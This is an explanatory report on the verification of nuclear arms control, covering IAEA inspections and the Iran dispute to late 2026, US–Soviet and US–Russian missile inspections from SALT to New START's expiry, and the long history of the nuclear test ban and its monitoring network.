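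The deal went well beyond ordinary safeguards. Iran agreed that for fixed periods it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kg of it. It also agreed to apply the Additional Protocol and to report a wide range of nuclear-related purchases. In exchange, the Security Council suspended its sanctions. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

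Talks to restore the deal failed when Iran rejected a draft in 2022. According to USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, by late 2024 Iran could have enriched enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, but would probably have needed several months, or more than a year, to build a warhead and fit it to a missile. The IAEA aims to check the most sensitive nuclear material only every four weeks, which supports the critics who call its deadlines out of date.

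On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found Iran in noncompliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

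The twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known operating enrichment plants. It also ended the inspectors' continuity of knowledge. Their last figure for Iran's most highly enriched uranium, enriched to up to 60 percent, is 440.9 kg. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This matches IAEA director general Rafael Grossi's warning that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, but as of November 2026 it had not verified the stockpile since the bombing, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

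Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out and accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's fear of attack is hard to dismiss, since the United States and Israel struck again on 28 February 2026. Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum on 18 June that allowed 60 days for talks on a final agreement, but the period ended in August without one, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). A senior Iranian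 security official said in September that Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again. Russia and China, which can both veto action by the Council, voted against, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers a response unlikely. The board used the same power in 2006 and the Council did act, but its permanent members were more willing to act together then. Grossi appealed to the Council in October for immediate access, but in November he told the board that the only inspections of the past quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. In December the Arms Control Association reported that Trump had cast doubt on talks with Iran (*Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*, 2026).

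The dispute also caused the 2026 NPT review conference to fail. After four weeks in New York, the conference president announced on 22 May that members had not reached consensus on a final document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the document no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on improving the review procedure, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

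The 2015 conference had failed too, over a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and so had the 2022 conference, over a Ukrainian power station under Russian occupation. The treaty still binds its 191 parties without these documents, and inspections elsewhere continue. But countries without nuclear weapons use the conferences to hold the nuclear powers to their promise on disarmament. In 2026, as Flatoff and Kimball recount, the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises worked together to strip specific commitments from the draft. The next conference is due in 2031.

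### Did the treaty cause the restraint?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons: the five recognised by the NPT, along with India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them in 1989. Robichaud argues that the number is low because most governments capable of building a bomb weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided against it. The NPT was one of several influences on that decision.

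Alliances were another check. After India's test, the United States renewed its promises to defend allies in Europe and Asia that gave up nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions among its own allies. Governments also faced the threat of punishment. The UN imposed sanctions on Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud gives perhaps the most weight to a shared norm, as most governments came to believe that the bomb had little military or political value.

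The small number of nuclear-armed countries does not show how much the treaty contributed. Countries that did not want the bomb found it easy to sign, and several that wanted it, including India, Israel and Pakistan, stayed out, so a low rate of proliferation among members would be expected even if the treaty had no effect. Seven countries also pursued nuclear weapons after signing, by a count that Baker cites.

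The most advanced of those countries' weapons programmes relied on separate, secret facilities. As far as anyone knows, no government in about fifty years has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a plant under comprehensive safeguards. A government that already has a reactor or an enrichment plant would save time and money by using it, so the inspections probably put the cheapest route out of reach. They didn't make Iraq or Libya want the bomb any less, but they made it slower and riskier to build, which gave others more time to find out and respond.

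Alliances explain well why countries such as West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb but relied on American protection, did not build one. They explain less well why Sweden, which belonged to no alliance at the time, gave up its programme. They also do little to reassure neighbours about each other. A country that accepts inspections gives its neighbours some evidence that they do not need their own bomb, and Robichaud thinks the treaty and the regional nuclear-weapon-free zones prevented some arms races this way. The first such zone opened in 1967, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined it.

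Robichaud describes guarantees, controls and pressure as reinforcing one another. They did in 2006, when an IAEA finding gave the Security Council grounds for sanctions. But since June 2025, force and inspection have worked against each other in Iran. The bombing set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but gave it a reason to keep inspectors out. Nobody outside the country can now account for material that the IAEA had been measuring until the week of the attack.

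## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to inspect each other's missiles?

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range nuclear arms without allowing inspectors into either country. By 1988, American officers were measuring missiles at Soviet bases. Inspections continued for most of the next three decades, but none have taken place since 2020.

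### What satellites could count

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas against missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors in each. The SALT I interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years.

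Moscow refused to admit inspectors, so each government relied on its own satellites and, as Baker adds, presumably its spies. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. A joint commission handled complaints.

The lack of inspectors determined what the negotiators could limit. Satellites could count silos and submarines fairly reliably, because silos are large, slow to build and immobile, and both countries built their submarines at known shipyards. But a photograph of a closed silo does not show how many warheads are on the missile inside. SALT I therefore limited launchers but not warheads. Between 1970 and 1975 the United States replaced single-warhead missiles in 550 silos with three-warhead ones, which added 1,100 warheads without adding a launcher. The Soviet Union soon did the same on a large scale. Both governments could check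 the SALT I limits well enough, but the limits did not cover warheads, the fastest-growing part of the arms race.

A second agreement, SALT II, partly closed this gap in 1979 with a counting rule. Once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as a multiple-warhead missile. Each side could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, so the rule still needed no inspectors. The US Senate never approved the treaty, though both governments broadly kept to it for several years.

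Satellites exposed one serious breach of the ABM Treaty. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help to guide interceptors. The Soviet government defended the radar until 1989, when it admitted that the radar broke the treaty. The treaty ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build wider missile defences.

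### Inspectors arrive

The next talks covered missiles that were harder to count from above. The Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads and could reach all of Western Europe, travelled on a truck and could be hidden in a forest or a shed. Negotiations on these intermediate-range missiles began in 1981 and broke down in late 1983, when new American missiles arrived in Europe. The talks resumed in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and he later accepted inspectors as part of a wider opening to the West. He and President Ronald Reagan signed the INF Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988.

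The treaty banned the missiles outright, which made verification simpler. Once the deadline for destroying them had passed, finding even one would prove a breach. If the treaty had instead set a ceiling of 300 missiles, an inspector who found one would still have to determine whether the total exceeded 300.

The United States had nobody to carry out these inspections. According to Willford's *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (1997), the Secretary of Defense created the agency on paper in late January 1988, and its first 40 staff arrived on 8 February. Many of the officers had served in missile units or as military attachés in the Soviet Union, and many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists. They rehearsed on American bases before the first real inspection on 1 July, less than five months after the first staff arrived.

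The agency had 241 people by the end of 1990 and more than 840 by the end of 1996. Most of the growth came from other work, especially a treaty on tanks, artillery and aircraft in Europe. But the US Congress warned in a law that verifying the INF Treaty alone was already placing "severe stress" on personnel, and that further treaties could soon require more people with technical and language skills than the government had.

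The Soviet Union set up a counterpart in its Defence Ministry under General Vladimir Medvedev, who described his inspectors as mostly senior missile officers with an average age of a little over 40. His account of an inspection appears in an official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The team landed at an agreed airport and had 24 hours to name the site it wanted to see. The hosts then had nine hours to get the team there, which is too little time to empty a missile base without a satellite or an inspector noticing. The inspection could last up to 24 hours.

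### How inspectors checked the SS-20

The checks on the SS-20 started with a Soviet declaration of how many of these missiles the country had, where each one was, and the length, width and weight of the missile, its launcher and its canister. The inspectors first had to be able to recognise an SS-20, so an American team led by a naval officer, John Williams, went to six Soviet sites. The team measured one missile, one launcher and one piece of support equipment picked at random from each group of missiles, and its figures became the standard for all later American inspections. An inspector could then use a tape measure to tell a banned missile from a legal one, and to rule out any shed or crate too small to hold a banned one.

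During the next 60 days, inspectors compared the declared numbers with what they found at the bases. American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites, while Soviet teams carried out 31, because there were far fewer American sites to inspect. Together they recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items on the treaty's lists.

The destruction of the missiles began that summer. Roland Lajoie, the American agency's first director, watched the first one destroyed at Kapustin Yar, a Soviet test site. In Anderson and Nelson, he recalls that the Soviets gave his inspectors complete access during the preliminary inspection. Inspectors attended every elimination, so each side could subtract the destroyed missiles from the declared total. The Soviets destroyed the last of their 654 SS-20s in May 1991, and, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the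 leaders of the American and Soviet teams both signed the report. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles of all types under the treaty and the United States 846.

The Soviet Union could still have built replacements. The factory at Votkinsk that had made the SS-20 also made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile that travelled on a similar truck. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* explains that the Americans had to be sure that a banned SS-20 was not leaving the plant inside a slightly larger SS-25. American inspectors therefore kept a long watch at the factory's gate, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Utah.

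These measures could not prove that the original declaration was complete, because inspectors had the right to visit only listed sites. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, another of the banned types. The Soviet Union had supplied them before the treaty and had not declared them. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had some. The missiles were few and made little military difference, but a change of government in East Germany, rather than an inspection, revealed them.

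### From launchers to warheads

Talks on the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) began in 1982. The treaty covered the long-range missiles and bombers that both countries chiefly relied on for their security. Baker notes that they accepted inspection of intermediate-range missiles before they accepted it for these long-range weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. Within five months the Soviet Union broke up, leaving long-range weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine's agreement to give up nuclear weapons removed the last obstacle, and the treaty entered into force in December 1994.

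The American and former Soviet teams spent 120 days in 1995 checking declarations for more than 100 sites. Willford counts 73 American inspections in the former Soviet Union and 36 inspections by the former Soviet teams. The two sides postponed only one, at a site near the fighting in Chechnya.

A dispute over a missile factory at Pavlohrad, in Ukraine, was harder to settle. The Americans flew in more than 60 tonnes of equipment and supplies to monitor its gates from January 1995. Ukraine said it had stopped making the missile in question in 1992 and that under the treaty the monitoring had to end by 31 May. The United States interpreted the relevant paragraph of the treaty differently. President Clinton eventually agreed to withdraw the team by that date in return for periodic inspections of the plant.

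START I assigned a set number of warheads to each launcher and still did not count the actual warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. If a type of missile counted as carrying ten, 50 of them came to 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer. Inspectors could check this upper limit without counting every warhead.

In 2002 Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT), also called the Moscow Treaty. It required each country to limit its deployed warheads to 1,700–2,200 by the end of 2012, but it had no verification provisions. START I inspections gave each side some evidence of what the other was doing, but they ended when START I expired on 5 December 2009 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Verification of New START*, 2010).

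Negotiators had started work on a replacement, New START, that spring. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in April 2010, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. The first American team landed in Russia on 13 April, according to the U.S. State Department's *Commencement of New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Inspection Activities* (2011). For the 16 months before that, neither country had any right to inspect the other's long-range forces.

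New START limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in service. It kept most of START I's methods but made them simpler and cheaper.

| Method | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Data exchange: each side lists its weapons and where they are | Every six months | Every six months |
| Notifications: each side reports changes between those lists | Required | Required |
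| Unique identifiers: a serial number for each weapon | Mobile land-based missiles | All long-range missiles and bombers |
| Inspections of bases and other sites | Many kinds, each with its own rules | Up to 18 a year, of two kinds |
| Permanent monitoring at factory gates | Yes | No |
| Flight-test data | Nearly all missile tests | Up to five tests a year, by agreement |

The methods work best together. Suppose Russia reports that it has moved a missile from a base to a repair plant. A satellite may see the convoy, and inspectors who visit the plant soon afterwards can look for the missile's serial number. The number prevents the host from passing off one missile as two by showing it at two sites. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* stresses that both countries got most of their information from their own satellites and sensors. Inspections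 confirmed that information and added details that the countries could not see from outside.

Flight-test data became less important over time. During a test, a missile broadcasts measurements such as its acceleration, which experts can use to estimate how much it can carry. Under START I, the two countries needed this information to decide how many warheads to assign to each type of missile. New START counted the warheads actually on the missiles, so checking its limits no longer required test data. The two countries still exchanged the data to reassure each other.

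### Counting the warheads on one missile

New START allowed each country ten "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with weapons in service, and eight "Type Two" inspections, at sites with only out-of-service weapons. Both countries used all 18 in the first year, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), and they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications by May 2012. Together they had carried out 328 inspections when inspections stopped in 2020.

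The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how a Type One inspection checked the warhead count. At a missile base, the hosts declared how many re-entry vehicles were on each deployed missile. A re-entry vehicle is the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere, and for these missiles the treaty counted each one as a warhead. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it so that the inspectors could count its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles beforehand, so that the inspectors could count them without learning about their design.

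Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose a country with 500 missiles has secretly added one warhead to 50 of them. If inspectors choose ten missiles at random, the chance that none of them carries an extra warhead is about 0.9 to the power 10, or 35 percent. The inspectors therefore have a 65 percent chance of catching the country within a year, and about 88 percent within two. A country that added a warhead to only ten missiles would have about an 18 percent chance of being caught each year, but the small gain would hardly justify the risk.

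The hosts had to declare a figure for every missile at the base before they knew which one the inspectors would choose. The State Department argues that the risk of exposure could deter Russia from hiding cheating with false declarations. But these inspections could not find missiles at a secret base, and New START did not limit warheads in storage or on short-range weapons.

### How the INF Treaty ended

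Inspections under the INF Treaty continued for ten years after the last missiles were destroyed, ending in 2001. The treaty itself had no end date, but after 2001 each country again relied on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729.

American intelligence officials said in 2018 that they believed Russia had tried to disguise the programme. Russia tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher, but only to distances under 500 kilometres. Neither test showed a forbidden weapon on its own, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia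 denied this and said the missile could not fly 500 kilometres. It also accused the United States of placing launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and the treaty ended. According to Baker's review, the strongest verification systems for American and Russian missiles had no known major failures and detected the few known attempts at serious violations. The Russian missile fits that record, since the United States did detect it, but five years of accusations did not persuade Russia to give it up. Inspectors probably would not have helped much had they still been working, because they had visited declared missile sites, and the evidence in this case came from flight tests.

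### How New START ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the inspections never resumed. They extended the treaty for five years in 2021. In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. It said sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The State Department replied that the Russian inspectors had the visas and flight routes they needed, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia for the first time of breaching New START, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023).

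Putin announced in February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but would keep to the numerical limits. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States stopped providing its own data in March and most notifications in June, and like Russia it refused inspections. Under a separate 1988 agreement, it continued to warn Russia of missile launches, according to the U.S. State Department (2023).

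The State Department said in its 2025 report to Congress that it had "high confidence" Russia had not gone far above New START's limits during 2024. But it could not certify that Russia had stayed within the 1,550-warhead limit, and thought Russia might have exceeded it slightly for part of the year. Russia had declared 1,474 warheads on 526 missiles and bombers in March 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. Its last declaration, for September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so putting a few more missiles into service or adding a warhead to some of them could have taken it over.

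Without inspectors, American intelligence could therefore rule out a large build-up but not a small breach. Such a breach may not have mattered much militarily. The State Department called it a serious compliance concern but did not conclude that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security. It also acknowledged that restoring inspections and data exchanges would not have removed all doubt about the exact number.

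New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to resume inspections. President Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that included China. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, blames the failure to extend the treaty mainly on the war in Ukraine and on American worries that China's build-up had made the US arsenal too small.

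### Since February 2026

There may have been an informal substitute for a time. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed reports of a "handshake deal" in which neither country would do anything drastic for six months while they talked about a future agreement. Those six months ended in August with no talks in progress. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals under the circumstances (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have begun "yesterday", and its spokesman expected any negotiation to be long and meticulous (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

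Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a "dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and announced no arms control talks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) found one possible change in China's position. Xi's published statement did not repeat Beijing's traditional condition that the two larger nuclear powers make deep cuts before it joins arms control. The omission is weak evidence of a change, however, and Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return for China halting its build-up.

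Analysts disagree about whether arms control should wait for China to join. Kroenig and Marine (2026) expect China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, so they consider treaties between Washington and Moscow alone inadequate (*Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*). The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommends accepting Putin's one-year offer, with verification added, and also seeking three-way talks. The Arms Control Association wants all five recognised nuclear powers to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model can be adapted to three powers and favours smaller agreements instead, including some on the use of AI in nuclear forces.

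A freeze or an informal promise could start at once, but it would leave both sides much as they were after 2023, confident about large changes and unsure about small ones. To be sure about small changes, they would need inspectors again. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) warns that the trained staff, routines and working relationships behind such agreements have been lost. Governments can rebuild an inspectorate quickly once they have a finished treaty. The American agency of 1988 had one, and it went from its first 40 employees to its first inspection in under five months. The talks that produced that treaty had begun more than six years earlier.

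## Why is a complete ban on nuclear tests still not in force?

Governments began negotiating a ban on nuclear test explosions in 1958, and in 1996 they agreed on a treaty that forbids all of them. An organisation in Vienna already runs a worldwide network to detect violations. But the treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine of them, including the United States, Russia and China, have not.

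### The Geneva experts and the moratorium

Fear of radioactive fallout made a test ban a public cause. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The two superpowers then repeated their argument of 1946. The United States wanted a control system before any ban, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. To get past this disagreement, they asked scientists what a control system could detect.

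Experts from eight countries met in Geneva on 1 July 1958. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) recounts that they agreed fairly easily on how to detect tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were harder. The experts had data from only one, an American explosion of 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to the energy of 1,700 tonnes of TNT.

Seismographs record earthquakes as well as explosions, and the experts knew of one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and the ground first moves up at some stations and down at others. But the ground's constant background vibration can hide the first movement from a small event. The Western experts estimated that existing stations could identify 90 percent of events equivalent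 to 20 kilotons or more, but only 5 percent of those equivalent to one kiloton or more.

Monitoring smaller explosions required more control posts. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110, while two American physicists calculated that a one-kiloton threshold would take about 650. The experts settled on a British compromise of about 170, which they expected to identify 90 percent of events down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, between 20 and 100 a year. The experts did not agree on who could order an inspection.

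The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union did the same. All three nuclear powers rushed through a last series of tests, and the moratorium began that autumn alongside formal talks.

In January 1959 the American negotiators reported that new tests in Nevada had made it look much harder to tell explosions from earthquakes. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew that the true number was about zero. A review took several years to find the error because the Air Force had kept its analysis so secret, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003).

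When scientists met again in late 1959, the Soviet and American delegations drew different conclusions from the same seismic records, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. The Soviets left out readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away, where seismic waves arrive weakly, while the Americans included them. As a result, the Soviets calculated a magnitude of 4.2 for a one-kiloton explosion, and the Americans 3.65. Because weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, the Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year had a higher magnitude than a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets concluded that 3,000 did.

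The Americans also presented a theory that a country could muffle an explosion by a factor of up to 300 by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. An American panel thought a factor of ten more likely. Digging such a cavity was hard even without having to hide the work. By 1965, an American project to build one for a 100-ton explosion had spent more than $3.2 million without starting construction.

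The Soviet Union ended a testing moratorium of nearly three years on 1 September 1961, with about a day's notice. American sensors detected the first explosion almost at once, but the Soviets had clearly been preparing for some time. The American weapons laboratories were not ready to test, because their government had not even let them buy cable in case it looked like preparation. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes the moratorium as a success that ended in failure.

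### Three inspections or seven

Meanwhile, the negotiators haggled over how many suspicious events a year inspectors could visit. The table tracks their positions, as recorded in Time's *World test ban chronology* and by Burr and Montford.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Second half of 1961 | As few as 12 | None, from November |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
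| February 1963 | 7 | 2–3 |
| July 1963 | Willing to accept a ban without inspections, if it left out underground tests | None |

A misunderstanding made the bargaining worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered to accept two to four inspections, and in December 1962 he agreed to two or three. Kennedy (1963) replied in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the only number Dean had mentioned was between eight and ten. Khrushchev answered that he considered inspections unnecessary and had accepted a few only to get an agreement. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviets would not go above three.

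The difference between three and seven inspections a year mattered. American data from 1962 suggested that the Soviet Union would have 10 to 15 unidentified seismic events a year of magnitude 4.75 or more. If three of 15 events were secret tests, inspectors who visited three events at random would have about a 52 percent chance of visiting at least one of the tests. Seven visits would raise the chance to about 88 percent. Neither government could use seismology to determine which of these risks was acceptable. Daley, who recommends the episode to people designing AI agreements, calls both three and seven political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept.

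Khrushchev mainly objected to having inspectors in the country at all. He wrote in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." His suspicion had some basis, since Eisenhower had wanted inspections partly to get qualified observers into the Soviet Union. In Washington, the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete ban, and Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Richards and Zavales doubt that he could have won enough votes even if Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

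When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators turned to a Western draft from the previous August that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each government expected to detect such tests with its own equipment, so the treaty did not need inspectors or a monitoring body. The three powers initialled it within ten days, signed it on 5 August and brought it into force on 10 October.

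The Limited Test Ban Treaty stopped the fallout from American, Soviet and British tests, although France and China continued testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Better seismology, but no ban

The failure in Geneva led governments to spend much more on seismology. Before 1960, the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on basic research in the field. A government panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on improvements, and Congress provided money on that scale. The United States set up about 125 standard seismograph stations, most of them in other countries. Seismologists also learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing the fast waves that travel through the Earth with the slower ones that travel along its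 surface. A shallow earthquake usually produces much stronger surface waves than an explosion of similar size.

Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963, although nobody had built the 170 control posts. If doubts about detection had been the only obstacle, a treaty banning all tests could have followed then, but it took nearly thirty more years. Poor seismology had hurt the case for a ban in 1963 by giving opponents a respectable argument. The superpowers still wanted to test new weapons after the science improved.

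The next agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited only the size of tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in July 1974, barred both countries from underground tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until December 1990, partly because the two governments disagreed about how to measure the size of an explosion from a distance.

The same bomb produces stronger signals in some kinds of rock than in others. Richards and Zavales give these formulas for the main American and Soviet test sites, where *m* is the seismic magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons:

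Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

Semipalatinsk: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A legal 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk would have had a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst using the Nevada formula would have estimated its yield at about 470 kilotons and concluded that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists attributed the high magnitudes to the geology.

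The two governments tackled the problem with the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. Instruments buried near each bomb gave the scientists a direct estimate of its yield to compare with records from distant seismographs. In 1990 the two countries agreed on new rules that allowed on-site measurements of their larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December. The experiments settled a technical argument quickly, but they took place only after Gorbachev accepted foreign inspectors at his missile bases.

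From 1976, seismologists from both blocs and from neutral countries met in Geneva as the Group of Scientific Experts, under the international disarmament conference there. They worked out how countries could record earthquakes in a common format and send the data to shared centres, but they had no mandate to debate whether to ban tests. They tried out their system in 1984 and 1991, and began a third, larger trial in 1995.

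### The 1996 treaty and its network

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty ran in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. The negotiators could build on the scientists' trials instead of inventing a monitoring system, which was probably the most useful result of the early technical work.

The disarmament conference could adopt the treaty only by consensus, and India blocked it. Australia therefore took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). The treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and its signatories set up a preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, to build the monitoring network before the treaty takes effect.

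The network will eventually have 321 stations of four kinds. Of these, 170 are seismic stations, the same number as the control posts planned in 1958. Richards and Zavales expected the 50 main seismic stations alone to detect more than planners in 1960 had expected from all 170 control posts. Another 11 stations detect sound from explosions in the oceans, and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air. The remaining 80 test the air for radioactive particles, and some also test it for radioactive gases. These samples can show that an explosion was nuclear, which a seismograph cannot. Analysts in Vienna combine the data and send member countries the time, place, depth and size of a suspicious event within hours.

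By the end of 2025, 293 stations were certified and working, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The organisation had 325 staff, and its 2026 budget is about $139 million at its own exchange rate of one dollar to the euro, close to what the IAEA had for verification in 2022. But money is getting tighter. By the end of 2025, members had paid about 84 percent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 percent a year earlier.

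The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017. The network was still incomplete when the first took place, and that explosion was probably smaller than one kiloton, well below the five-kiloton threshold of 1958. Baker finds no known major failure in the network's record. But North Korea announced its tests, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a small explosion that a country tried to muffle.

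### Nine missing ratifications

The test ban treaty cannot take effect until 44 specific countries ratify it. All 44 had nuclear reactors and took part in the work of the disarmament conference. The rule was meant to prevent a ban that bound everyone except the countries able to build a bomb, but it also let any of the 44 block the treaty, including India, which had already rejected the text. If the negotiators had required only a fixed number of ratifications, the treaty could have been in force for years, but the United States, Russia and China would still be outside it.

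Tonga signed and ratified the treaty on 7 July 2026 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*), bringing the totals to 188 signatures and 179 ratifications (CTBTO, 2026). This does not bring the treaty closer to entering into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify it first. Of those 44, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

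The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test its weapons again. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, when Putin said Russia was matching the American position.

Most governments have behaved as if the ban were in force. The CTBTO counts only ten occasions of testing since 1996, compared with more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has tested this century. The treaty and its monitoring network probably helped, but the United States, Russia and Britain had already stopped testing before the negotiations began.

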